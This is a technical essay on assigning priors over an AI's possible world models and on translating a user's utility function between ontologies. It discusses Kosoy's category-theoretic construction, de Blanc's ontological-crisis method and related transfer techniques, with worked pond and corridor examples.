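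A uniform prior on the 16 labelled machines gives each of the six asymmetric machines a probability of 1/8 and each of the four symmetric ones 1/16. A uniform prior on the 10 unlabelled machines gives each of them 1/10. The symmetric machines therefore have a total probability of 0.25 under the labelled prior and 0.4 under the unlabelled one, which affects predictions. If the machine is equally likely to start in either state, the chance that the output never changes is 0.75 under the labelled prior and 0.80 under the unlabelled one.

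The gap grows quickly with the number of states. A machine with n states and k automorphisms, counting the identity, has n!/k labelled versions. A chain of ten states, in which each state leads to the next and the last leads to itself, has no symmetry, so it has 10! = 3,628,800 labelled versions. If every state instead leads to itself and shows clear, the machine has only one. A uniform prior on labelled machines makes the chain more than 3.6 million times as probable as the motionless machine, while a uniform prior on unlabelled machines makes them equally probable.

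Both priors are legitimate. Filling in the table of rules at random gives the labelled prior, and counting ontologies that differ only in names as one gives the unlabelled prior. But a designer should know which one they have chosen, and that requires looking at the automorphisms.

Marking one of the two states removes the ambiguity. If each machine also has a starting state, there are 32 labelled machines. Swapping the state names always changes which name marks the start, so the machines form 16 pairs and the two uniform priors agree. Kori and Watanabe have a version of their category with initial states, which its morphisms must preserve. Giving one state a reward of 1 and the other 0 has the same effect on the count. With three or more states, symmetries can remain among the unmarked states.

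### Numbering the states instead

Kosoy also describes a simpler alternative, which is to number the states and require a prior that does not depend on the numbering. Treutlein and colleagues do something similar. Because any objects could serve as labels, they consider only problems whose states, actions and observations are numbered from 1, and they draw at random from the relabelled versions of a given problem.

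This works for finite models. With its actions and observations fixed, the pond model is a list of the twelve probabilities in its table. Numbering the sick state first gives a different list. The row for leaving the pond alone changes from 0.8, 0, 0.9, 0.4 to 1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9. A prior that doesn't depend on the numbering must treat the two lists alike.

A designer can take any prior on unlabelled ontologies and divide each ontology's probability equally among its numbered versions. Adding the shares together recovers the original prior. This causes no measure-theoretic problems either. Pinciroli's *Countable Borel equivalence relations and quotient Borel spaces* shows that when the classes are finite, one can choose a representative from each by taking its smallest member. For POMDPs, this could mean listing the probabilities under every numbering and keeping the list that comes first in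 numerical order.

However, both uniform priors satisfy the requirement, so it doesn't settle the question raised by the count. The uniform prior on the ten machines gives each labelled version of an asymmetric machine probability 1/20 and each symmetric machine 1/10, and swapping the names leaves these probabilities unchanged. The requirement excludes only priors that depend on the names themselves, such as one that favours machines that settle in state 0.

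Numbering also makes symmetries easy to overlook. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, two players each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Players who share no labels can't agree on one of the nine, and if each picks among them at random, they match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. They do better by choosing the tenth lever, the only one they can both identify. Numbering the levers makes the nine look distinct, so the problem is easy to miss until someone checks for automorphisms. A user and an AI could face the same difficulty. If the user's word "healthy" refers to one of two states that an automorphism exchanges, the AI can't work out which one from any description of the model's structure. Checking can also be laborious. Treutlein and colleagues note that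 finding the automorphisms of such problems is as hard as the general problem of deciding whether two networks have the same shape.

A set of models leaves out the maps between models of different sizes. Renumbering four states never produces a two-state model, so a prior that ignores numbering treats the owner's ontology and the biologist's as unrelated. It can give each a probability, but it doesn't record that two of the biologist's states correspond to "healthy". Without that map, the owner's reward can't be applied to the biologist's states. A designer could list the maps separately, but a complete list, together with how the maps compose, would amount to the category. For finite models, then, the category adds no new priors. It makes the symmetries and maps explicit, and Kosoy claims only that it seems the more natural approach.

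### Infinitely many states

The simpler alternative fails when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and renumbering them doesn't change the prior. Let p₂ be the expected probability that state 1 leads to state 2 under a given action, p₃ the same for state 3, and so on. A renumbering can swap states 2 and 3 while leaving state 1 alone, so p₂ = p₃, and by the same argument all these probabilities are equal. There are infinitely many of them and their sum can't exceed 1, so they must all be 0. State 1 therefore never leads to another state. The same is true of every other state, so the only infinite ontologies this prior allows are ones in which the state never changes.

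Ackerman, Freer and Patel (2012), in *Invariant measures concentrated on countable structures*, prove a general theorem behind this. A finite structure always has a probability distribution over its numbered versions that does not depend on the numbering. A countably infinite structure has one only if fixing finitely many of its elements never forces another to stay fixed. A rule that gives each state a definite next state violates this condition unless every state leads to itself, because fixing a state also fixes its successor.

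A designer might therefore allow only some renumberings. For example, an agent might be able to move one cell left or right along a corridor that runs forever in both directions. Each cell permanently shows either clear or green, and under the prior a separate fair coin flip determines which. If the designer numbers the cells in order, two corridors are isomorphic exactly when one is a shifted copy of the other. Shifting the numbering leaves the prior unchanged, but there is still no satisfactory way to sort the corridors into ontologies.

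Ideally, some rule would give every corridor a number, so that two corridors got the same number exactly when they were isomorphic. The rule should also be Borel, which roughly means regular enough for probability theory to handle. Mathematicians call an equivalence relation smooth if it has such a rule. Goncharuk (2025), in *Anti-classification for flows on two-tori*, gives a short proof that a similar relation, between points on a circle, isn't smooth. For the corridors, the argument goes like this:

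1. Suppose there is such a rule. Shifting a corridor doesn't change its number, so it doesn't change whether the number is below some threshold.
2. Any property of the coin flips that survives every shift has probability 0 or 1.
3. Each threshold therefore has either almost every corridor below it or almost none. This is possible only if almost all corridors have the same number.
4. Almost all corridors would then be shifted copies of a single corridor. But a corridor has only countably many shifted copies, each with probability 0, so together they also have probability 0. This is a contradiction.

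Pinciroli shows that when a relation's classes are countable, as they are here, they form a well-behaved space for probability exactly when the relation is smooth. When it isn't, the usual theorems are likely to fail. In the corridor's case, every measurable collection of ontologies has probability 0 or 1, although no single ontology has a positive probability. An AI with this prior couldn't assign 70% probability to one group of ontologies and 30% to the rest. Marking the cell where the agent starts removes the problem, as it did for the two-state machines, because the agent can then identify each corridor by the colours to the left and right of that cell.

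Other infinite ontologies are even harder to compare. According to *The complexity of the Structure and Classification of Dynamical Systems* (2022), isomorphism between countably infinite networks isn't itself Borel, so no method that uses only countable resources can decide in general whether two of them match. The same is true of POMDPs, because any network can be encoded as a POMDP with a state for each node and each link, and observations that reveal which kind of state it is. Each node leads to itself, and each link leads to either of its two ends with probability 1/2. Two such POMDPs are isomorphic exactly when the networks are.

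These results constrain priors over all infinite models, but a designer may not need such a prior. Computer programs can specify only countably many ontologies, so a designer could give each one a probability directly, without spreading it over numbered copies. Kosoy's construction also avoids numbering by choosing an index at random and then taking the ontology attached to it.

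## Assigning probabilities to objects in a category

Ordinary probability theory starts with a measurable space, a set with a list of the subsets that can have probabilities. A category of ontologies doesn't come with such a list. Kosoy solves this by specifying which families of ontologies count as measurable, where a family attaches an ontology to each point of an ordinary measurable space. An AI can then choose a point at random and take the ontology attached to it.

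For example, an AI might draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and choose the owner's two-state pond model if the number is below 0.7 and the biologist's four-state model otherwise. The two models then have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But some sets of numbers are too irregular to have a length. If the AI chose the two-state model whenever the number fell in such a set, that model would have no well-defined probability. The definition of a measurable family has to exclude such cases.

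### Measurable families

A family X consists of an ordinary measurable space of indices and, for each index q, an object X(q) of the category C. A map from X to another family Y consists of a measurable function f from the indices of X to those of Y and, for each q, a morphism from X(q) to Y(f(q)). These morphisms must vary measurably with q.

Families and their maps form a category of their own, MF. Kosoy doesn't construct it for every C, so a designer has to supply it, along with a functor B from MF to the category of measurable spaces. A functor sends objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms in a way that respects composition. B forgets the ontologies, so it sends a family to its index space and a map of families to its function on indices. Kosoy asks for the following:

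1. The families over a one-point index space form a category equivalent to C, since each of them contains a single object.
2. If Y is a family over I, and f is a measurable function from J to I, there is a family over J whose object at j is Y(f(j)). It comes with a map to Y. Any other map into Y whose function on indices has the form f∘h factors through it in exactly one way, using h.
3. Two maps of families are equal if they have the same function on indices and the same morphism at every index.
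4. A map of families is an isomorphism if its function on indices is an isomorphism and so is its morphism at every index.

A functor that allows this change of index is called a Grothendieck fibration. *Markov Fibrations* (Rischel, 2025) uses this standard tool to describe indexed families in general. In the example above, the designer could attach the two pond models to the indices 1 and 2, then change the index along the function that sends numbers below 0.7 to 1 and all others to 2.

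Kosoy summarises the last requirement by saying that families over the same base are isomorphic if they are isomorphic at every index. Strictly, the requirement applies only when there is already a map between the families. Isomorphisms chosen separately at each of uncountably many indices might not vary measurably. Finite POMDPs avoid this problem because each index has only finitely many isomorphisms, so a designer can always take the first in some numerical order.

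For POMDPs, *Representing Polish groupoids via metric structures* (2019) suggests a concrete definition of a measurable family. The states of all the ontologies form one large space, and a function sends each state to the index of its ontology. The spaces and the function must be Borel, and only countably many states can share an index. Yes-or-no relations between states, such as "this action leads from s to s′ with probability above 1/3", can encode the probabilities, and these relations must also be Borel.

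Kosoy wasn't sure whether her conditions were sufficient or necessary. They are not sufficient, because they still hold if the only measurable families are constant, with the same object at every index. Every draw from a constant family gives the same ontology, so an AI couldn't assign 70% probability to one ontology and 30% to another. The missing condition is that a designer can cut an index space into countably many measurable pieces, choose a family on each piece, and join them into one family. The same should hold for maps.

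A similar theory for sets includes this condition. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) defines a quasi-Borel space as a set with a collection of admissible functions from the real line into it. Constant functions are admissible, and so is any function formed by applying a measurable function on the real line and then an admissible function. Kosoy's change of index covers both rules. Under the remaining rule, admissible functions chosen on countably many separate pieces of the line join to form an admissible function.

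### Random ontologies

In Kosoy's construction, a random object is a pair (X, μ), where X is a measurable family and μ is a probability measure on its index space. A map from (X, μ) to (Y, ν) is a map of families whose function on indices carries μ to ν. That is, the probability under ν of any measurable set of Y's indices equals the probability under μ of the set of X's indices that the function sends into it.

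A map of this kind is a *quasi-isomorphism* if its morphism at every index is an isomorphism. Kosoy makes all quasi-isomorphisms reversible, a step called localisation, so the descriptions they connect count as the same random object. For example, the family over the interval from 0 to 1 has a quasi-isomorphism to the family over {1, 2} with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Indices with total probability 0 also make no difference, because the inclusion map from the remaining indices to the full index space is a quasi-isomorphism.

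The construction should ignore differences in naming. Suppose a family over {1, 2} contains the pond model with states "healthy" and "sick" at index 1 and a copy with states named 0 and 1 at index 2, and each model has probability 1/2. This family should be equivalent to having the pond model with probability 1.

To check this, we send both indices to a single point, which then has probability 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. We leave the states at index 1 unchanged, and at index 2 we rename 0 as "healthy" and 1 as "sick". Both morphisms are isomorphisms, and the joining condition combines them into a map of families, so this map is a quasi-isomorphism and the two descriptions agree. If index 2 had the biologist's model instead, the morphism that merges its four states into two would still give a map, but not a quasi-isomorphism.

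The construction should also give ordinary probability when C is just a set S, regarded as a category whose only morphisms are identities. A measurable family is then a measurable function φ from an index space I to S, and the check goes as follows:

1. A random object is a pair (φ, μ), which is an ordinary random variable with values in S. It carries μ to a probability measure on S, its distribution.
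2. Consider the family indexed by S itself, in which each element is its own index, with this distribution as its probability measure. The function φ is a map from the original family to this one, and at every index its morphism is an identity. It is therefore a quasi-isomorphism.
3. Any map between families must leave the attached elements of S unchanged, since there are no other morphisms. It can therefore connect only random variables with the same distribution.

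Each random object thus corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure on S. For instance, a coin toss and the parity of a die roll give the same random element of {0, 1}. Heunen and colleagues reach the same result more directly. They also define a probability measure as a pair of an admissible function and a measure on the real line, and they treat two pairs as the same when they assign the same probability to every measurable subset.

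### An unproved claim about fractions

After localisation, a map between two random objects can be a long chain that alternates between ordinary maps and reversed quasi-isomorphisms. Kosoy states that the quasi-isomorphisms admit a *calculus of right fractions*, which would reduce every chain to one reversed quasi-isomorphism followed by one ordinary map. She thought this should clearly be right but hadn't written down a proof.

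According to nLab's *calculus of fractions*, the quasi-isomorphisms must include all identities and be closed under composition, which is easy to check here. They must also satisfy two further conditions:

- The Ore condition: if a quasi-isomorphism v and a map f have the same target, there is a quasi-isomorphism v′ and a map f′ with the same source, such that v∘f′ = f∘v′.
- Cancellability: if f and g are maps with the same source and target, and v∘f = v∘g for some quasi-isomorphism v, then f∘v′ = g∘v′ for some quasi-isomorphism v′.

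The Ore condition fails if every measurable space can serve as an index space. With the axiom of choice, we can split the interval from 0 to 1 into two sets that each meet every Borel set of positive length. Each set inherits a probability measure from the interval. If every index has the same ontology, the inclusion of either set in the interval is a quasi-isomorphism. But the two sets are disjoint, so no index space with a probability measure can map to both sets with the two maps agreeing in the interval.

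Restricting the index spaces to standard Borel spaces solves this problem. These spaces are either countable or equivalent to the real line. *Equivalence and Conditional Independence in Atomic Sheaf Logic* (2024) constructs the common index space that the condition requires by drawing a point of the shared target and then, given that point, drawing an index from each side independently. The necessary conditional probabilities always exist on standard Borel spaces but may not exist on other measurable spaces. The families and the remaining maps then follow from Kosoy's own conditions.

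The restriction is minor. *Categories of abstract and noncommutative measurable spaces* (2025) notes that an infinite product of standard Borel spaces can have only countably many factors. That is enough for an AI that makes one observation a day forever.

Cancellability fails even on standard Borel spaces. Take a family over {1, 2} with the same ontology at both indices, each with probability 1/2. Let f be the identity, let g swap the two indices, and let v collapse the family onto a single copy. Then v∘f = v∘g, because the copies are identical. But any v′ into the family sends each index of its domain to 1 or 2, which g then swaps, so f∘v′ and g∘v′ are never equal.

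Ignoring differences of probability 0 doesn't help. *Equivalence and Conditional Independence in Atomic Sheaf Logic* proves that, in the category of standard Borel probability spaces with such differences ignored, two maps are equal if they agree when preceded by the same map.

The claim is therefore false as stated. Stronger conditions on families wouldn't help, although Kosoy wrote that if the claim failed, her conditions must be too weak. Change of index already gives the two copies and the exchange for any category that contains an object. The localisation still exists, but its maps are harder to describe. Neither of the checks above depends on fractions.

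### Lost symmetries

The localisation also erases some symmetries of ontologies. Suppose that an ontology M has two states, H and S, and that exchanging them changes none of its probabilities. Take a family with two copies of M, each with probability 1/2.

1. Let t exchange the two copies without renaming any states, and let v collapse both copies onto a single M, also without renaming states. Applying t and then v has the same effect as applying v alone. Since v is reversible after localisation, t must be the identity.
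2. Let w also collapse both copies onto M, but exchange H and S in the second copy only. Applying t and then w exchanges the states of the first copy and leaves those of the second alone.
3. Applying w and then exchanging H and S in M does exactly the same. Since t is the identity and w is reversible, exchanging H and S in M must be the identity too.

The same method, with n equally likely copies, removes a symmetry that returns every state to its original place after n repetitions. The pond model has no such symmetry, so it isn't affected.

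Suppose the user values H at 1 and S at 0. One map from the AI's model may send one state to H and another to S, while a second map does the reverse. The two maps assign opposite rewards to these states, but localisation can make the maps equal. The localised category therefore can't be used to transfer the reward to the AI's model.

A designer can avoid the problem by including a reward function in each ontology and requiring morphisms to preserve it. Exchanging H and S is then no longer a symmetry. Any remaining symmetries exchange only states with equal rewards, so losing them doesn't change the value of anything.

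### Measures on isomorphism classes

A designer who only needs probabilities could leave out the maps and work with isomorphism classes, which group objects that differ only in naming. Sawin and Wood (2022) take this approach to random groups, rings and modules in *The moment problem for random objects in a category*. They define the *moment* of a random object at a fixed object G as the average number of epimorphisms from the random object to G. For finite groups, epimorphisms are the structure-preserving maps that reach every element of G. A random group that is equally likely to have one element or two has a moment of 1/2 at the two-element group.

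Sawin and Wood prove that moments which don't grow too fast determine the probability of each isomorphism class, and they give a formula for it. They also prove that if the moments of a sequence of distributions converge to values that don't grow too fast, the distributions converge too. A result like this could help show that an AI's beliefs about ontologies converge as it learns.

However, finite POMDPs don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem allows only countably many classes of objects that have no smaller quotient, but there is a different one-state POMDP for every probability of seeing a clear surface. Allowing only rational probabilities would fix this. But the theorem also requires the quotients of each object to form a modular lattice, and the quotients of a POMDP with four states that look the same and never change don't form one.

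Kosoy compares her measurable families with stacks, which are generalised spaces that track the symmetries of their points, and wonders whether to make the analogy more formal. In *Measures on differentiable stacks*, Crainic and Mestre (2016) represent stacks by groupoids, which are categories whose morphisms are all isomorphisms. For *proper* groupoids, whose symmetry groups are compact, they prove that measures on the stack correspond one to one with ordinary measures on the space of isomorphism classes. Finite POMDPs with fixed actions and observations have finite symmetry groups, so tracking symmetries probably doesn't change which priors over them are possible.

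Symmetries can still make one prior more natural than another. *The volume of a differentiable stack* (2008) starts from a way of measuring groupoids that counts a point with a finite symmetry group as 1 divided by the size of the group. Under this measure, the six asymmetric two-state machines from the previous section count as 1 each and the four symmetric ones as 1/2 each, for a total of 8. Dividing by the total gives each asymmetric machine a probability of 1/8 and each symmetric one 1/16, the same as under the uniform prior on labelled machines.

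Statisticians often keep the labels and require that they carry no information. Gerstenberg (2022), in *Exchangeable Laws in Borel Data Structures*, imagines a statistician who picks individuals from a large population, numbers them, and records data about them and their relationships. Gerstenberg proves a general version of de Finetti's theorem, which says that any distribution unaffected by renumbering is a mixture of simpler ones with an independence property. This setup suits data from a random sample, but a user doesn't draw hidden states at random and report how they are related. The setup also keeps the requirement that rules out most infinite ontologies, as the previous section explained.

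### What a learning agent would still need

An AI also has to update its probabilities. Kosoy's definition doesn't include a rule for this, but one from Heunen and colleagues carries over. Their example is a regression in which the unknown is a function, a straight line with random slope and intercept. Five noisy measurements reweight the random source, and dividing by the total weight gives the new probabilities. If the total is zero or infinite, the operation returns an error.

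In the pond example, the source of randomness is the index. Suppose the AI asks the owner whether they would worry about a pond that looked and smelled fine, and the owner says yes. The chances of a yes are the same as in the earlier example.

| Index | Ontology | Prior | Chance of yes | After a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two states, "healthy" and "sick" | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | Two states, 0 and 1 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
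| 3 | Four states | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

The two copies of the owner's model together have a probability of about 0.34, the same as if the AI had merged them before asking. In general, the AI can merge copies before or after asking and get the same result, as long as each answer has the same probability under isomorphic ontologies. The order would matter if the likelihood depended on the names of the states.

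Expected utility works similarly. If v(q) is the value of a plan under the ontology at index q, the plan's expected value is the integral of v with respect to μ. This requires v to be measurable and to have the same value for isomorphic ontologies, so the reward must again be part of the ontology. For the chemical treatment, the integral gives the same values as in the earlier example, both before the owner answers and after the owner says yes. It does not solve the problem of finding a common scale for the rewards.

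An AI may also need to predict that its user's ontology will change. Suppose an owner who reads the biologist's report has a 60% chance of adopting the four-state model. The function that changes the index would then have to be random, which Kosoy's conditions don't cover. Rischel explains that re-indexing a family no longer makes sense when a probability kernel, which gives a random output for each input, replaces the function. Random maps of indices are still related to random maps of families, and Rischel's *Markov fibrations* describe this relation using Markov categories, an abstract treatment of probability in which morphisms represent random processes.

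A learning guarantee is harder to supply, but there is a simple one for predictions when an ontology has a positive prior probability p. The AI's averaged prediction gives every sequence of observations at least p times the probability that this ontology gives it. If a prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the AI's total score never falls more than ln(1/p) below the ontology's. For the two-state pond model, p is 0.7, so the limit is about 0.36. Treating the two copies as different ontologies would weaken the limit to ln(1/0.35), or about 1.05.

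If the index is continuous, however, every ontology may have probability 0, which makes the limit infinite. This happens, for example, if the chance that a healthy pond stays healthy could be any number between 0 and 1. The AI can still learn if nearby ontologies make similar predictions, but a proof would need a measure of distance between ontologies, which neither the category nor its measurable families provide. Good predictions also don't guarantee low regret, as in Kosoy's example of two hypotheses that no experiment can tell apart.

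## Translating a utility function from an old model to a new one

In 2011, de Blanc proposed that programmers write an agent's goal by hand in a model they understand, then use a systematic procedure to translate it into any other model. Like Kosoy, he imagines a prior over many ontologies. The programmers would translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on, so it would start with a complete goal. But de Blanc's agent is uncertain only about which ontology describes the world. It knows which one its goal refers to, whereas an AI that follows Kosoy's proposal has to work that out.

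### Building the map

De Blanc simplifies the problem to one old model and one new one. Both are *finite state models*, which are finite POMDPs without rewards where the observation depends only on the current state. Both models have the same actions and observations because these belong to the agent's body.

The translation uses a stochastic map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state s, φ(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to the old state t. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is the average

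U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U₀(t)

The remaining problem is to choose φ. De Blanc requires that φ ignore the names of the states, that it be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic, and that it be nearly an isomorphism if the models are nearly isomorphic. Only the last requirement matters in practice, since an agent has no reason to replace a model with an isomorphic one. De Blanc argues that two models of the same reality should resemble that reality, and therefore each other. This is plausible when an agent corrects a measurement, but less so in his own example of an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics.

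An isomorphism has an inverse, so he also looks for a map ψ from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be the inverse of φ. He then borrows *bisimulation* from computer science, which here means that each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old model's transition probabilities, and translate the result back with ψ. This prediction should be close to the one the new model makes directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state and its translation should produce similar observations.

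De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q). It is zero when the two are equal and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. Write T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ for the old and new tables of transition probabilities under action a, and Z₀ and Z₁ for the tables of observation probabilities. He chooses φ and ψ to minimise

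Σₐ [ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) ] + D(Z₁ ‖ Z₀φ) + D(Z₀ ‖ Z₁ψ)

where D adds up the divergences for all the states in a table. A reader in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, asked why he had chosen this divergence, which isn't symmetric. The paper gives no reason, but the choice affects the result, as his example shows.

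### A corridor with one more cell

In the corridor example from earlier, the agent believes that there are four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It now discovers that there are five. De Blanc searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. This can get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and his program found several of these. The best φ from ten runs was:

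| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row also gives a translated goal. If the agent wanted to stand in old cell 4, the new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so it should go to the right-hand end of the longer corridor. De Blanc considered this answer the most plausible.

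Now suppose that the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. The new utilities are 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The second cell is still the best, but the middle cell is now worth about half as much, although no cell in the old model had an intermediate value. The agent would choose a 60% chance of reaching the second cell, with a utility of 0 if it failed, over a guaranteed place in the middle cell, but it would choose the middle cell if the chance were only 40%.

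The half-and-half split comes from the divergence. A step to the right can end in four different cells of the new corridor but in only three of the old one. If φ and ψ were both deterministic, a simulation through the old model would give some real result a probability of 0 and the total divergence would be infinite, so at least one of the maps has to be probabilistic. Even the best pair simulates the middle of the corridor poorly. A step to the right from new cell 3 takes the agent to cell 4, but the simulation gives this a probability of only 0.36 and puts the agent at the right-hand end with probability 0.50.

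De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the corridor ends, and the old corridor's inner cells return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. But the new corridor's middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.28, because the old corridor has no similar cell.

### What the goal was about

Suppose the programmers chose old cell 3 because there is a charging point two steps from the left-hand wall. The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent goes to new cell 4, three steps from the wall. Old cell 3 was two steps from the left-hand end and one step from the right-hand end, and no cell in the new corridor is both. The criterion favours the distance to the right-hand end, so the translation would have been correct if the programmers had chosen the cell for that distance. The two models are the same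 whichever reason the programmers had, so no method that uses only the models' structure could give the right answer in both cases.

A new theory often comes with an account of how it relates to the old one. For instance, a surveyor who measured the corridor could say that the missing cell was next to the right-hand wall. A designer should then use this information instead of searching for a map. De Blanc's method is for agents that have only the two models. Another reader in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thought it premature to search for specific algorithms, because choosing an ontology involves so many philosophical problems.

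De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. It does not cover agents whose sensors or motors change, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, which would help anyone building an agent to serve those values.

### Mixtures of states

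Kosoy has a more technical doubt. She argues that if no experiment could distinguish a state from a lottery over other states, the two should have the same utility, since otherwise the goal would depend on something unobservable. Her instrumental reward functions meet this condition by definition because they depend only on how the world would respond to the agent's actions, but she saw no reason why de Blanc's translated utilities should meet it.

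A small invented example shows that they don't always. In the old model, a pond is permanently healthy or permanently sick. A healthy pond has utility 1 and a clear surface with probability 0.9, while a sick pond has utility 0 and a clear surface with probability 0.4. In the new model, a pond is either newly filled or established. A newly filled pond becomes established after a day and stays established, and both kinds have a clear surface with probability 0.6. The only action is to leave the pond alone. No sequence of observations could distinguish a newly filled pond from an established one, so the two should have the same utility.

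Minimising de Blanc's criterion gives the newly filled pond a utility of 0.40 and the established pond about 0.49. The value 0.40 comes from the observations, because a pond with a 0.4 chance of being healthy is clear with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. The established pond's value also depends on how ponds change over time. When the new model simulates the old one, every pond is established after a day, so this state has to represent both "still healthy" and "still sick". That moves its probability of being healthy away from the value that best fits the observations and towards one half. This doesn't affect the newly filled pond, because no pond is newly filled after a day.

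A designer could avoid this case by merging states that behave identically before translating the utility function. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study such mergers to simplify the simulated worlds in which developers test AI agents. They point out that this method, called bisimulation, leaves other linear dependencies in place, such as a state that behaves like an equal mixture of two others. Merging states that are merely similar doesn't help either, because it distorts the model's predictions.

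### One map instead of two

Sorg and Singh (2009) had already published a more reliable method when de Blanc wrote. Their paper, *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, aims to reuse what an agent has learned in one task when it faces another. Like de Blanc, they map new states to probability distributions over old ones, but they use a single map and require that translating and then acting give the same result as acting and then translating. In the notation above, T₀ᵃφ = φT₁ᵃ for every action a. These equations are linear in φ, so convex quadratic programming can find the map in time that grows polynomially with the number of states, and it will find an exact solution if one exists. De Blanc's criterion multiplies two unknown maps together, which is why his search could get stuck.

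Sorg and Singh also require the averaged old rewards to equal the new ones. An agent in an ontological crisis can't use this condition, because the new model has no rewards yet. It could instead require the observation probabilities to match, so that Z₀φ = Z₁. For the two ponds, the modified conditions have an exact solution, which gives both a utility of 0.40. In general, under an exact solution, each new state and the mixture of old states assigned to it have the same chance of producing each observation on any single day, for any fixed sequence of actions. Their chances of producing a sequence of observations over several days can still differ. Each new pond is clear on two successive days with probability 0.36, but a pond with a 0.4 chance of being permanently healthy is clear on both with probability 0.42. An exact solution meets Kosoy's condition if any two different mixtures of old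 states differ in at least one of the single-day chances.

The corridor has no exact solution because its middle cell is two steps from each end. It would be old cell 3 counting from the left and old cell 2 counting from the right. The algorithm can still minimise the squared errors, but the guarantee about mixtures no longer applies.

### Distances between models

Another approach is to measure how far each new state is from each old one. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state s of one MDP and a state s′ of another as

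d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W(T₁(· | s, a), T₂(· | s′, a)) }

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, and W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into another. Two states are therefore close if they have similar rewards and lead to states that are also close.

The distance limits how much reward an agent can lose by reusing an old policy. If the policy was optimal in the old model and each new state is within ε of the old state it maps to, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.2, out of a possible total of 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound held in Tao and colleagues' experiments on randomly generated MDPs, while an earlier measure of similarity did not bound the loss. They also give a version of the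 bound for models with different actions, a case that de Blanc left open.

But this distance also needs a reward in both models. Without the reward terms, every distance is 0, because nothing else separates the states. A designer could again use observation probabilities instead, but the bound would no longer limit the loss in reward.

### Matching patterns instead of states

When two models have different sensors as well as different states, there may be no direct way to compare their states. The *Gromov-Wasserstein distance* doesn't require such a comparison. It is computed by searching for a matching under which states that are close together in one model correspond to states that are close together in the other. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have used it to let a learner imitate an expert with a different body. The Gromov-Wasserstein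 distance takes more computation than the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) transfers human preferences to new robot tasks. People first compare pairs of trajectories in source tasks, and the system learns a compact representation of the differences within each pair. In a new task, it matches unlabelled pairs to labelled ones that play a similar role, copies the labels across, and gives less weight to doubtful matches. The robot then trains on the copied labels without further human feedback. On manipulation and locomotion benchmarks, PrefO2O did as well as or better than methods trained on real human labels for the new task. An earlier method, PEARL, matched the raw trajectories and needed states and actions to have the same number of dimensions in every task.

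This is the closest that recent work comes to translating values automatically, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the tasks are related and that people's preferences across them have a common structure. People may prefer efficient movement and a stable grip in almost any manipulation task. It is much less clear that a preference for healthy ponds has a counterpart in a model that includes toxin.

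Matching by internal distances alone also can't distinguish a corridor from its mirror image, because reversing the order of the cells doesn't change the distances between them. De Blanc avoids this by fixing the observations. The survey mentions a similar remedy, supplying a few known correspondences and letting the algorithm match the rest.

*TERRA* (2026) shows that the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between two domains can also reveal when no good translation exists. Under the paper's assumptions, any map between the domains has an error of at least half this distance, when the distance accounts for both transitions and rewards. A large distance therefore rules out an accurate map, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the best map preserves what the user cared about.

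### Models that an AI has learned

These methods all assume that both models are available and that their transition probabilities are meaningful. A modern AI system usually learns its model from data, and the model can be useful without being accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three systems that learn a hidden representation of their environment and predict how it will change. Systems that earned high rewards often had not learned faithful dynamics, particularly when they were trained on images. A map chosen to match such a model's dynamics would reproduce its errors.

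Separately trained models may grow more alike. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found that world models built on different image encoders became more similar as they learned to predict changes in their environments, although a gap between convolutional and transformer encoders lasted throughout training. This evidence concerns pairs of AI models, so it doesn't show that an AI's model will come to resemble its user's.

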